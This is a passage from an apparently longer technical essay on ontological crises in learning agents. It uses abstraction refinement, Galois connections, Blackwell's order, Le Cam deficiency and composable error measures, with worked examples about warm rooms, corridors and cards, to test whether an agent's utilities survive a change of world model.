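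Wachter and Zhang use a similar procedure and illustrate it with a program that first sets a counter to either 2 or 1,000. At each later step, the program lowers the counter by 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise fails. It succeeds if the counter reaches 0. The better choice is 2, which gives a success probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

| Blocks of counter values | Bounds on the best chance of success |
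|---|---|
| below 1; 1 or more | 0 to 0.3 |
| below 1; 1; 2 or more | 0 to 0.09 |
| below 1; 1; 2; 3 or more | 0.09 to 0.09 |

After two splits the answer is exact, although all the values from 3 to 1,000 are still in one block.

Kattenbelt and colleagues tested their procedure on models of four network protocols and a method for reaching random consensus. They stopped when the bounds differed by less than one part in 10,000. The table shows the largest model of each kind, using whichever of their two ways of splitting they rated better for that model.

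| Model | States | Blocks at the end | Time with splitting (seconds) | Time to solve the full model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 2,092,513 | 855 | 3,300 | 270 |
| Wireless LAN | 1,295,218 | 3,605 | 4,625 | 90 |
| CSMA/CD | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 3,580 | 134 |
| FireWire | 84,152 | 7,956 | 833 | 25 |
| Random consensus | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 34,133 | 14,956 |

The biggest reduction, for the Zeroconf protocol, is about 2,400-fold. The paper's text describes reductions of up to four orders of magnitude, more than its figures show. But solving the full model directly was faster in every case, mostly because the prototype built the full model before dividing it into blocks. Wachter and Zhang avoid this by building the blocks from the program text. Their tool brought the bounds to within a millionth of each other in all eight problems where they compared it with its predecessor. In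 four of those problems, the older tool had found no lower bound above 0.

### Nested bounds as a test of preservation

A judge can adapt this method by giving each old state s a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound H(s) in place of a single utility. A new utility function U′ then passes if

L(q(x)) ≤ U′(x) ≤ H(q(x)), for every state x of N.

The new states may have their own bounds, which must lie within the old ones. If a third model splits the new states again and its bounds lie within the second model's, they also lie within the original ones. Setting both L and H equal to the old utility gives exact transfer.

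With bounds of 0 and 15 on "warm", utilities of 12 for dry rooms and 4 for damp ones pass. The absurd assignments that average transfer allowed, such as −10 for dry and 70 for damp, trigger a warning. The judge can also combine the two tests. If the warm block must average 10 and each state in it must be worth between 0 and 15, then a dry warm room must be worth between 8.3 and 13.3. A damp one can still be worth anything from 0 to 15, because it makes up only a quarter of the block, but the average alone would not have limited its value.

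Bounds can also guarantee that particular choices stay the same. In the earlier choice between heaters, steam always warmed the room and the electric heater did so with probability 0.8. Suppose every warm room must be worth within h of 10, and cold rooms stay at 0. Steam is then worth at least 10 − h, and the electric heater at most 0.8 × (10 + h). Steam is certain to stay ahead as long as

10 − h > 8 + 0.8h,

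which means that h must be below about 1.1. A judge who wants to protect this choice can set the bounds accordingly. With the wider bounds of 0 and 15, steam is worth between 0 and 15 and the electric heater between 0 and 12, so either might be better.

A warning is harder to interpret. When the agent later split "warm and damp" into a clean state worth 8 and a mouldy one worth −2, the averages were right, but −2 was below the lower bound of 0. Something may have corrupted the agent's goal, or the designer may think a mouldy room is worse than a cold one and have chosen the lower bound without thinking of mould.

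### From coarse values to fine ones

This ambiguity doesn't arise in abstract interpretation, because the bounds come from the detailed system. Wachter and Zhang start with values or probabilities for individual states and compute the lowest and highest in each block. If the calculation is correct, every state falls within its block's bounds. An agent in an ontological crisis has utilities for the coarse states and needs them for the fine ones. It can't compute α_l(U′) or α_u(U′) before it has U′, so somebody has to supply L and H. We then have to assume that these bounds enclose the right utilities, because the mathematics can't prove it.

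The map γ goes from coarse to fine, but it gives every state in a block the same value, so applying it to the old utilities is exact transfer.

Under Ranzato and Tapparo's description of γ, γ(H) is the highest new utility function whose upper bounds are at most H, and γ(L) is the lowest one whose lower bounds are at least L. Any utility function between the two is acceptable, and γ gives no reason to prefer one over another. For example, if "diamond" has bounds of 0 and 100, a carbon-13 diamond may be worth anything from 0 to 100.

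Reversing the roles of the two sides doesn't help. The connection for lower bounds can also be written as

γ(v) ≤ w exactly when v ≤ α_l(w).

This is a Galois connection that starts from the coarse side, with γ in the role α had before. It takes a known coarse valuation v and returns the best fine one, which seems to be what the agent needs. But "best" here means the smallest valuation whose lower bounds are at least v, which is exact transfer again.

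Average transfer doesn't form a Galois connection. Ranzato and Tapparo note that a map α has a matching γ only if it preserves least upper bounds, and averaging doesn't. Utilities of 12 for dry and 4 for damp average 10 over the warm block, and so do 8 for dry and 16 for damp. The least upper bound of the two takes the higher utility for each state, giving 12 and 16, which average 13. So there is no highest utility function with an average of at most 10, which is what γ would have to return.

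Bounds can vary within a block. *Abstractions of Sequences, Functions and Operators* (2025) sets up a Galois connection that describes a function coarsely by a set of simpler functions that bound it, such as straight lines. A judge could use this for Colthurst's agent, which wanted to reach the far end of a line and then learned to distinguish 100 positions instead of 10. Requiring the utility of position x to lie between x/10 − 0.9 and x/10 would permit both exact transfer and a smooth rise. It would also rule out any utility function that ranks position 10 above position 19, because position 10 can be worth at most 1 and position 19 at least 1. But the judge has to know that utility should rise along the line, and the old utilities are only evidence of that.

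γ is more useful when the goal itself needs no refining. In the example of the cold room, the goal was to make the room warm, and "warm" was a single state in both models. The bounds of 0.6 and 0.8 came from the new model's transition probabilities, which the agent has as soon as it adopts that model. Nobody had to decide how good a damp cold room is in itself. If the old model had put the chance of success at 0.9, the judge would know that it was too optimistic about every cold room. So Galois connections can bound how useful a state is as a means to an old goal, but they can't determine whether damp matters for its own sake.

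Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) also start from the detailed model in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*. They build coarse models of systems such as an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. They look for small sets of facts that guarantee an outcome and group the states that share them. They compare three ways of describing how a group behaves: averaging its transition probabilities, putting bounds on each probability, and letting an opponent pick the state. Letting an opponent pick performed best. However, the overall method has to analyse the whole detailed model before it can find any groups.

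To get around this, Schmidt and colleagues suggest solving a small version of the problem exactly and applying the groupings to larger versions. In their experiments, the groupings often carried over. A judge could try something similar by asking the designer to value a few kinds of warm room in detail. If mould accounts for most of the differences between the answers, the judge could set separate bounds for mouldy and clean rooms, including kinds the designer never saw. These bounds would at least rest on some fine-grained values, although a new kind of room might still differ in a way that none of the examples did.

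### Measuring the difference in precision

The order on coarse descriptions shows which of two is more precise but not by how much. Zheng and Yao measure the difference by counting states that fit a description but can't occur. For example, if x and y are positive whole numbers whose product is at most 6, the tightest separate range for each is 1 to 6. Those ranges allow 36 pairs, but only 14 have a product of at most 6, so the other 22 are spurious. Octagons are more precise because they also bound the sums and differences of variables. In the three-bit arithmetic that Zheng and Yao use for this example, an octagon reduces the number of spurious pairs to 13.

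They applied this count to 2,006 formulas that two program analysers generated, leaving out 1,094 others for which counting took too long. A description's precision is the share of the states it allows that can really occur.

| Description | What it records | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | A range for each variable | 76.1% |
| Zone | Ranges and bounds on differences | 76.6% |
| Octagon | Ranges and bounds on differences and sums | 77.2% |
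| Known bits | Which binary digits of each variable are fixed | 85.7% |

Octagons are in principle at least as precise as intervals, but here they gained only 1.1 percentage points and took about 12 times as long on average. Known bits did much better than either. But known bits don't rank above intervals in the order, because each excludes some spurious states that the other allows. On average, known bits excluded 12.9% of the spurious states that intervals allowed, and intervals excluded 3.5% of those that known bits allowed.

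Zheng and Yao count every spurious state equally, but a utility function that is wrong about one deadly kind of warm room is worse than one that is slightly wrong about a thousand harmless kinds. The gap H(s) − L(s) is a better measure for judging values because it is in units of utility. If a new model narrows the bounds on the value of warm rooms from 0 and 15 to 8 and 12, the gap falls from 15 to 4, which shows how much the uncertainty about that value has shrunk.

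## When neither model refines the other

Exact transfer, average transfer and the bounds from Galois connections all need a coarse-graining map from the new model to the old one. Sometimes no such map exists, as in De Blanc's corridor, the first worked example of an ontological crisis.

The agent's new five-cell model does not refine its old four-cell one, even though it has more states. Old cell 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no cell in the longer corridor is at both of those distances.

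To prove that no coarse-graining map respects the agent's moves, suppose that q sends the five new cells onto the four old ones. Then q sends exactly two new cells, i and j, with i further left, to the same old cell, and each of the others to its own old cell. Because the moves are deterministic, step 4 of the refinement test requires that stepping right from i and from j lead to the same block, and that stepping left from i and from j also lead to the same block.

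- If j is not the right end, stepping right leads to cells i + 1 and j + 1. These are two different cells and are not the pair i and j, so q sends them to different old cells.
- If j is the right end and i is cell 1, 2 or 3, stepping right leads from i to i + 1, while an agent in cell 5 stays put. Again q sends the two resulting cells to different old cells.
- If i and j are cells 4 and 5, stepping right leads to cell 5 from both. But stepping left leads to cells 3 and 4, which q separates.

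Merging any two cells therefore breaks a move. The four-cell model doesn't refine the five-cell one either, because a map from four states can't reach all five. The two models are incomparable under the strict test, even though de Blanc's search found a good approximate map between them.

Under Armstrong's looser definition, which has no separate test for actions, a map that merges cells 4 and 5 could qualify if the environments are single cells. The agent would then be satisfied to stop one step short of the end.

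Armstrong makes a related point about the move from Newtonian mechanics to relativity. Physicists found that the two theories nearly agree at low energies and that relativity is more accurate where they diverge, not that both correctly described parts of a single reality. A test that requires exact agreement along a map would also fail to rank these two theories.

### Sorting a room by temperature and by time of day

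Two models can be consistent with each other even if neither refines the other. Suppose the agent that values "warm" at 10 and "cold" at 0 has a broken thermometer, and adopts a model with the states "day" and "night", which it tells apart by a clock. In each model, both states have probability 0.5. If some days are cold and some nights are warm, neither model refines the other.

To value "day", the judge has to know how often days are warm. Let p be the probability of "warm and day". This determines the other three combinations:

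| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | p | 0.5 − p | 0.5 |
| Cold | 0.5 − p | p | 0.5 |

The judge can copy the old utilities to the four combinations and then give "day" the weighted average of the two it contains, as average transfer requires:

[10p + 0 × (0.5 − p)] / 0.5 = 20p.

"Night" gets 10 − 20p. So "day" can be worth anything from 0, if every day is cold, to 10, if every day is warm. Neither model contains p, and an agent that has never had a clock and a thermometer at the same time may have no record of it.

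The four combinations form a common refinement of the two models. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) treats pieces of information as partitions of one set, ordered by coarseness. Any two partitions then have a coarsest common refinement and a finest common coarsening. For example, suppose one person sorts the rolls of a die into low (1, 2, 3) and high (4, 5, 6), and another sorts them into odd and even. The coarsest common refinement has the blocks {1, 3}, {2}, {5} and {4, 6}. The finest common coarsening has one block, because 1, 2 and 3 are all low, 2 and 4 are both even, and 4, 5 and 6 are all high.

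The room is like the die whenever all four combinations can occur. The only model that both of the agent's models refine has a single state, with utility equal to the overall average, 5. A judge who carried over only what this common coarsening supports would keep that average but lose the preference for warmth.

Other incomparable models have more in common. Suppose one model of a deck of cards has the states "heart", "diamond" and "black", and another has "red", "club" and "spade". Neither refines the other, but both refine the model that has only "red" and "black". If the goal gives red cards 10 and black cards 0, exact transfer works in both models. The same is true of any goal that depends only on distinctions found in both models.

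The corridor agent's goal of standing at the right end is of this kind. If we sort cells by what the agent sees, both corridors have the same three blocks: the left end, the right end and everything between. (The three blocks fail the test for actions, since stepping right from the middle block reaches the right end from only one of its cells. The models agree about which place is good but not about how far away it is.)

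### A round trip

Suppose p = 0.4, so four fifths of days are warm. The agent switches from temperature to time of day, and later gets a new thermometer and switches back. Each time, it gives each state the average value of the combinations in that state.

| Combination | Probability | Value when sorting by temperature | Value after switching to time of day | Value after switching back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
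| warm day | 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 6.8 |
| warm night | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| cold day | 0.1 | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| cold night | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 3.2 |
| average | | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For example, the final value of "warm" is (0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.5 = 6.8. The average stays at 5 throughout, but an agent that would once have given up 10 units of utility to make a cold room warm will now give up only 3.6.

Each switch multiplies the gap between the two utilities by 4p − 1, which is 0.6 here. If p is 0.25, the time of day gives no information about warmth. A single switch then gives day and night a utility of 5 each, and switching back gives warm and cold rooms 5 as well.

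Each switch consists of a refinement, from two states to four, and a coarsening, from four states to two. The refinement loses nothing, because if the judge copies 10 to both kinds of warm room and then averages them, the result is 10 again. The coarsening loses information because it averages a warm day worth 10 with a cold day worth 0, and the resulting 8 doesn't show which days were good. If the agent had kept the four-state model throughout, it would have returned to 10 and 0.

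### When a common refinement exists

Two models that differ only in how they classify states always have a common refinement. *Quantum realism and quantum surrealism* (2012), a work on the foundations of quantum theory, notes that two variables can always be given a joint distribution by multiplying their probabilities. In the room this gives p = 0.25, which makes day and night equally good. An agent that combined its models this way for convenience would lose its goal at the first coarsening. It needs the right common refinement, which requires measuring p.

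Models that overlap may contradict each other. Fritz and Chaves (2011), in *Entropic Inequalities and Marginal Problems*, study whether a single joint distribution can agree with several given distributions, each covering some of the variables. The given distributions must at least agree on the variables they share. If one model gives "warm" a probability of 0.5, and another gives "warm and dry" and "warm and damp" a total of 0.6, no model can refine both while keeping both sets of probabilities.

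The two corridors contradict each other about what the agent will see. Suppose a model K refined both corridors and also predicted the same sights as each. From any state of K, four steps left bring the agent to the left end of both corridors. Three steps right then bring it to the right end of the four-cell corridor, but only to the fourth cell of the five-cell one. K would have to predict both that the agent sees the right end and that it doesn't. (If sights didn't matter, K could have 20 states, one for each pair of an old cell and a new cell.)

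Three models may be compatible in every pair but not all together. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells a story by the mathematician Ernst Specker. A seer promises his daughter to any suitor who can predict which of three closed boxes contain gems. Every prediction marks at least two boxes as both full or both empty, and the seer makes the suitor open two such boxes. One is always full and the other empty. With ordinary boxes, a suitor who guessed at random would be right about the two boxes one time in four.

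Suppose an agent has three models, one for each pair among three boxes. In each model, exactly one of the two boxes is full, and each is equally likely to be the full one. Any two of these models have a common refinement. For example, if boxes 1 and 2 always differ, and boxes 2 and 3 always differ, then boxes 1 and 3 must match, and the common refinement has "full, empty, full" and "empty, full, empty" as its two equally likely states. But in the third model boxes 1 and 3 always differ, so no model refines all three, which a judge who compared the models two at a time would miss.

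Fritz and Chaves use a version with coins and suggest that such results would mean either a systematic error or a mechanism that depends on which two coins someone flips together. An agent might well have learned its three models under different conditions. It could remove the contradiction by adding those conditions to its model, but then "box 1 when opened with box 2" and "box 1 when opened with box 3" would be different facts. If the agent's goal was for box 1 to be full, the judge would have to decide which of these facts the goal was about.

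When each variable has finitely many outcomes, the judge can check for a joint distribution by linear programming. The unknowns are the joint probabilities, which can't be negative and must add up to the given probabilities. But n yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ unknowns, which is more than a billion for 30 facts. Fritz and Chaves also note that some classes of the problem are NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for them.

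They develop tests based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. These tests can prove that models contradict each other but not that they are consistent. In the box example, each box has one bit of entropy, and so does each pair, because opening one box reveals what is in the other. Three boxes that always match have the same entropies but are consistent, so the tests can't distinguish the two cases.

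### Which model is better depends on the decision

Blackwell's theorem, a result in statistics, gives a practical meaning to incomparability. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) studies experiments whose result probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent using it can do at least as well as one using the other. An experiment is a garbling of another if someone could produce its results from the other's alone, perhaps by adding random noise.

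An experiment A is at least as useful as B for every decision exactly when B is a garbling of A. A garbling can never be more useful than the original, since an agent with the original could produce the garbling itself. The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for two possible states of the world, but did not know whether it held in general. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell gave a new proof that also covers infinitely many.

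We can treat a model's states as the results of an experiment, since they carry information about the detailed condition of the world. A coarse-graining map is then a garbling without noise. For example, an agent that knows a card's suit can always work out its colour. If neither model is a garbling of the other, each must be better for some decision. Knowing whether the room is warm is more useful for deciding whether to light the stove, while knowing whether it is day is more useful for deciding whether to turn on a lamp.

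When sources are noisy, a change in payoffs alone can reverse their ranking. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent has to guess which of two equally likely states, A or B, is true. A correct guess earns 2 in state A and 1 in state B. A detector that is wrong 10% of the time in state A, and never in state B, gives an expected payoff of 1.4. A detector that is wrong 10% of the time in state B, and never in state A, gives 1.45. Swapping the payoffs for A and B would reverse the ranking of the detectors.

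Rauh and colleagues also show that two sources can be equally informative about a coarse model and incomparable about a finer one. Suppose the room is warm and dry with probability 3/8, warm and damp with probability 3/8, and cold with probability 1/4. Sensors A and B each light up in two thirds of warm rooms and never in cold ones, so an agent that distinguishes only warm from cold has no reason to prefer either. But damp makes no difference to sensor A, while sensor B lights up in every dry warm room and only a third of damp warm ones.

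Suppose the agent has two possible responses. One yields a payoff of 1 in a damp warm room, the other yields 1 in a cold room, and neither yields anything in a dry warm room. The expected payoff is 1/2 with sensor A and 3/8 with sensor B. But if the agent has to say whether the room is warm and dry, it is right 5/8 of the time with sensor A and 7/8 of the time with sensor B.

Two partitions always have a coarsest common refinement, but Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) show in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that two noisy sources may have no equivalent under Blackwell's order when the world has more than two possible states. Several other sources may each be more informative than both, with none a garbling of all the rest. A judge would then have to choose among them.

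### Le Cam's deficiency

Many experiments are incomparable in Blackwell's order. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) loosens the order so that it ranks more pairs. In the 1960s the statistician Lucien Le Cam took another approach and measured how far one experiment is from being able to replace another.

The two experiments must concern the same unknown quantity θ. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, gives the example of a physicist who wants to estimate the half-life of carbon-14. The physicist could count how many atoms decay in two hours, or measure how long a million atoms take to decay. The two experiments produce different kinds of data, but both kinds depend on the half-life.

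Suppose someone has data from experiment P and tries to imitate the data from experiment Q. They may use any rule T for converting the data, including one that adds noise, but T can't depend on θ because they don't know it. The deficiency of P relative to Q is the error of the best such rule in the worst case:

δ(P, Q) = min_T max_θ TV(T P_θ, Q_θ).

P_θ and Q_θ are the distributions of the data when the unknown quantity is θ. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. (With infinitely many possibilities, the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum.)

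The deficiency is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P, which is when Blackwell's order ranks P at least as high as Q. Otherwise, it measures how badly the order fails, as *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) explains. If the deficiency is above zero in both directions, the experiments are incomparable. *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) notes that deficiency obeys the triangle inequality but is not symmetric, so it is a directed distance. The larger of the two deficiencies is a symmetric distance, called Le Cam's distance.

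*Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) proves that if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the deficiency δ(P, Q) is the largest amount by which the expected payoff with Q can exceed the expected payoff with P in any decision problem.

In the room, θ is one of the four combinations of temperature and time of day. Suppose an agent knows only that it is day and must imitate a thermometer, so it reports "warm" with some probability a. On a warm day it should always report "warm", so the error is 1 − a. On a cold day it should never report "warm", so the error is a. The agent does best by choosing a = 0.5, which makes both errors 0.5. The same holds at night, so the deficiency is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for an agent that has a thermometer and must imitate a clock.

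If one model refines the other, the two directions differ. The four-state model can imitate the thermometer perfectly, so its deficiency relative to the thermometer is zero, but the thermometer's deficiency relative to the four-state model is 0.5. This directed distance can therefore distinguish gaining detail from losing it, unlike the bisimulation metrics.

Statisticians use the same comparison when they sort continuous data into cells. *Bayesian Prediction under Moment Conditioning* (2025) points out that the deficiency from the data to the cells is zero, while the reverse deficiency measures how well the cells can reconstruct the data. For sufficiently regular distributions, the paper's bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of observations, so a coarse description that does little harm with one observation may do much more with a thousand.

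Deficiency measures only the worst case, so it can be uninformative. In the room it is 0.5 for every p between 0 and 0.5, even if p is 0.499 and warm nights hardly ever happen. Wang notes that fixing the probabilities in advance would give a different criterion, which in the room is the probability of a wrong report. At p = 0.4, the agent should report "warm" by day and "cold" at night, and it is wrong with probability 0.2. At p = 0.499, it is wrong with probability 0.002. This criterion is more useful to a judge, but the judge again has to know p.

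Deficiency is also hard to compute. Mariucci writes that exact calculations are rare, so statisticians usually look for upper bounds. The easiest bound applies when both experiments produce the same kind of data. The agent can then use the data unchanged, so the deficiency is at most the largest total variation distance between P_θ and Q_θ over all θ.

### What the judge can do

The refinement order does not rank incomparable models or measure how much value is at stake. If p is 0.499, "day" is worth 9.98, almost as much as "warm", and if p is 0.25, it is worth 5, but the order does not distinguish these cases. It also cannot show that one model nearly refines another. The corridor proof works equally well for corridors of 100 and 101 cells, although the extra cell would hardly affect most goals.

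One option is to suspend judgement. This makes sense if the judge lacks a fact that somebody could find out, such as p, and the agent can use its old model in the meantime. It makes less sense as a general policy, because a judge who rejected every change that the order left unranked would have kept physicists from adopting relativity. Also, an agent whose thermometer has broken can't keep using a model that depends on the thermometer's readings.

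A common refinement is better when the models are compatible and the judge knows how they fit together. In the four-state model of the room, warm states are still valued at 10 and cold states at 0, so the monotonicity criterion holds exactly. But the agent then has to keep the larger model, because coarsening it brings back the loss. Two models with 1,000 states each may have a million combinations, and an agent may have switched models because it needed a smaller one.

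The agent could also keep both models and use whichever suits the decision. Wang proves that such a collection is at least as good as a single source in every decision problem exactly when that source is a garbling of some lottery over the collection. The lottery's odds must be the same for every decision, and the agent must be told which source it drew. But the agent may lose this advantage if one source has to serve several decisions at once. Two specialised sources and a general one in an example of Wang's give these expected payoffs:

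| Source | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Average if one source must serve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.725 | 0 | 0.3625 |
| Specialist B | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.3625 |
| Generalist | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

For each decision alone, one of the specialists is best, but if the agent has to choose one source for both, the generalist is best. An agent that commits to one model for a long plan has the same constraint. If the plan depends on both temperature and time of day, the agent may do better with a rough model of both than with an accurate model of only one.

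If the models contradict each other, they have no common refinement, so the judge has to measure how closely they agree. De Blanc's fit does this for the corridor, and Armstrong's length does it for relations between models. Deficiency does not apply directly, because the two corridors have no shared θ. The judge could supply one, such as the agent's true position in metres, but would then be relying on a third model that describes the corridor better than the other two.

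Even when deficiency applies, it compares the models' information, not their values. The four-state model has zero deficiency relative to the thermometer, and it still would if its utilities gave every cold room 10 and every warm room 0.

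## Judging a long series of updates

An agent that keeps learning may change its model hundreds of times. The judge can check each new model against the one before it, but can use these checks to certify the whole series only if the maps between neighbouring models combine into a map from the latest model to the first, and the errors of the individual steps limit the error of that combined map.

Exact refinements meet both conditions, because their maps compose and there are no errors to add up. The latest model therefore gets the same utilities whether the agent transfers them in one step or in a thousand. But a model that corrects an old prediction usually fails the strict test, so a judge who wants agents to improve their predictions has to accept some error at each step.

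### Small errors that make a large one

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives an example in which two small errors combine badly. A room has two air conditioners, and their settings and the room's temperature are all numbers from 1 to 100. In the detailed model M, the temperature is almost always 1 unless the first air conditioner is set to 100. If it is, the probability of temperature n falls off as 1/n³, or as 1/n² if the second is also set to 100. A simpler model M′ omits the second air conditioner's influence, and a still simpler model M″ omits both influences.

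When someone sets both air conditioners to 100, the chance of a temperature above 1 is 39% in M, 17% in M′ and 1.2% in M″. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.22 from M to M′ and 0.39 from M′ to M″. The divergence from M to M″ is 1.52, more than the maximum of 0.61 that a judge might expect from adding the two steps.

This happens because the divergence weights the disagreement about each outcome by that outcome's probability in the first of the two models. High temperatures are much less likely under M″ than under M′, but this adds little to the divergence in the second step because they are already fairly unlikely under M′. With the weights from M, the same disagreements contribute 1.30 instead of 0.39, and 0.22 + 1.30 = 1.52.

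Rischel and Weichwald also show how to construct cases in which the divergence of both steps is arbitrarily small but the total divergence is arbitrarily large. A judge therefore cannot limit the total divergence by limiting the divergence of each step. De Blanc's fit uses the same divergence, so good fits at every update do not guarantee a good fit between the first model and the last.

(These steps remove detail, while most of an agent's updates add it. The judge can treat each old model as a simplification of the new one and read the series backwards.)

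### An error that adds up

Rischel and Weichwald replace the divergence with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two distributions an outcome comes from. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information the outcome gives about the coin flip, and the distance is the square root of the divergence. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no outcome in common. In the example, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, less than their sum.

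Comparing whole models requires two translations. A measurement function turns detailed outcomes into coarse ones. An intervention kernel turns a coarse action into a random choice among detailed ones, so that "heat the room" might mean the steam heater 70% of the time and the electric heater otherwise. The judge can then predict the result of a coarse action either by using the coarse model directly, or by drawing a detailed action from the kernel, running the detailed model and applying the measurement function to the outcome. The error of the map between the models is the largest distance between these two predictions across all coarse actions.

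Replacing a prediction from the coarsest model, M″, with the prediction obtained through M′ changes it by at most the error of that step, e₂. The judge then replaces M′ with M inside the calculation, which changes the result by at most e₁ because applying the same translation to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most e₁ + e₂. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also never grows under translation, but it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so this argument does not work for it.

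The distance also limits how much expected utility can change. By Pinsker's inequality, if utilities lie within a range of width R, the expected utilities of two distributions at distance d differ by at most √2·d·R. For example, if a temperature above 1 has utility 10 and a temperature of 1 has utility 0, the bound for M and M″ is 5.2. Their expected utilities are 3.9 and 0.1, a difference of 3.8.

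### Should the judge choose a metric on outcomes?

The Jensen–Shannon distance does not depend on how different two outcomes are. A model that predicts 21 degrees when the true value is 20 can be as far from the truth, by this measure, as one that predicts 90. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had proposed an error measure based on a metric on outcomes, which lets the modeller count some mistakes more heavily than others.

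Rischel and Weichwald object that to choose a metric on the coarse outcomes, the modeller has to decide how much each coarse variable matters, even though the question is whether to use those variables. They also object that a modeller who knows the model's purpose well enough to choose a metric could directly check whether the model recommends good actions. If the purpose is unknown, they prefer a measure of general resemblance.

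The judge of an agent's values is somewhere between these cases, because the old goal gives a purpose but may not cover the new distinctions. If the measure doesn't depend on the goal, the judge doesn't have to guess about those distinctions, but also can't use what they do know, for example that confusing warm with cold matters more than confusing two shades of wallpaper.

The choice of metric can also make the total error larger than the sum of the errors from each update. Suppose two outcomes are 1 apart in one model and 2 apart in the next. Translating a prediction into the second model then doubles its error. Rischel and Weichwald note that the usual remedy is to allow only maps that never stretch distances.

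### Comparing models through reality

This kind of error measures how much the old and new models differ, and they may differ because the new one is right. A judge who adds up these errors will therefore count an agent's corrections against it.

Rischel and Weichwald describe a game that measures a model's error against reality instead. One player chooses an action. A coin flip then determines whether to carry it out for real or to draw an outcome from the model. The other player sees the outcome and gives a probability p that it was real. That player scores 1 + log₂ p if it was and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it was not. The paper prints minus signs in place of the plus signs, which would reward wrong guesses. The best expected score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and reality, in bits.

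This gives the judge a bound that does not grow with the number of updates. If the first model and the latest one are each within 0.1 of reality on the old measurements, they are within 0.2 of each other, even after a thousand updates. But the bound covers only predictions, and two agents can predict a room's temperature equally well while wanting opposite things.

### Armstrong's length

Armstrong's length of a map also adds up, and it leads to a simple bound on expected utility. His maps are relations that link old states to new ones, and probability flows along the links. If a relation r fails his two inequalities, the length L(r) is the smallest adjustment to the two distributions that would make it satisfy them:

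L(r) = min [ Σ |Q₀(w₀) − Q₀′(w₀)| + Σ |Q₁(w₁) − Q₁′(w₁)| ],

where the minimum runs over all pairs Q₀′ and Q₁′ for which r satisfies the inequalities. The adjusted distributions don't have to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the old model gives "warm" a probability of 0.5, and the new one gives its two warm states a total of 0.6. Raising the old probability of "warm" by 0.1 and lowering "cold" by 0.1 makes the models agree, so L(r) = 0.2. In terms of flow, 0.1 of the probability cannot move between the models along the links, and the length L(r) is twice that amount.

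The length is zero exactly when r preserves probability. If r satisfies the inequalities, no adjustment is needed. Conversely, if the smallest adjustment is zero, the adjusted distributions equal the original ones, so the originals satisfy the inequalities.

Suppose r links a first model to a second and p links the second to a third. Armstrong proves that the combined relation has length at most L(r) + L(p), provided that every state with positive probability is linked to a state with positive probability in the neighbouring model. This condition lets him adjust only the outer models. *Generalised models as a category* shows that relations satisfying the inequalities compose, so the combined relation satisfies them between the adjusted outer models.

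*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* objects that some of Armstrong's conditions concern the probabilities of individual states, which makes no sense for continuous distributions. For finite models, the triangle inequality holds even without the condition. For example, if 0.1 of the probability cannot cross r and 0.05 cannot cross p, at least 0.85 of the middle model's probability can cross both, so at most 0.15 cannot cross the combined route.

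### A bound on expected utility

Now suppose that utilities agree along r, so that U₀(w₀) = U₁(w₁) whenever r links w₀ to w₁. For a coarse-graining map, this is exact transfer. Let Q₀′ and Q₁′ be the adjusted distributions that attain the minimum. Because r satisfies the inequalities for them, there is a joint distribution J over linked pairs that has Q₀′ and Q₁′ as its marginals. Therefore

Σ Q₀′(w₀)U₀(w₀) = Σ J(w₀, w₁)U₀(w₀) = Σ J(w₀, w₁)U₁(w₁) = Σ Q₁′(w₁)U₁(w₁).

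The two adjusted models have the same expected utility. Let u be the largest absolute utility in either model. Undoing the adjustments changes the two expected utilities by at most u times the size of the adjustments, which is L(r) in total. So the original expected utilities E₀ and E₁ satisfy

|E₀ − E₁| ≤ L(r)·u.

When the probability of warmth rises from 0.5 to 0.6, expected utility rises from 5 to 6. The bound on this change is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The judge can tighten it by first subtracting 5 from every utility in both models, which reduces u to 5 and the bound to 1, the actual change. If linked utilities differ by up to δ, as they may under average transfer, the bound increases by δ.

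The bounds on individual updates add up over a series. If utilities lie between −5 and 5, fifty updates of length 0.01 can change expected utility by at most 2.5.

The requirement that utilities agree also excludes the relation that links every old state to every new one, unless every state has the same utility.

Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, suggests measuring the severity of an ontological crisis by L(r), which is small if the two models make similar predictions or differ only in unlikely situations. A goal that assigns −1,000,000 to some rare disaster makes u a million, so the bound becomes nearly useless.

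Ordinary learning also scores high on this measure. When the agent finds that the room is warm and drops the state "cold", the length is 1, although its values have not changed. To count only changes of model, a judge should compare both models on the same evidence.

### Costs on maps

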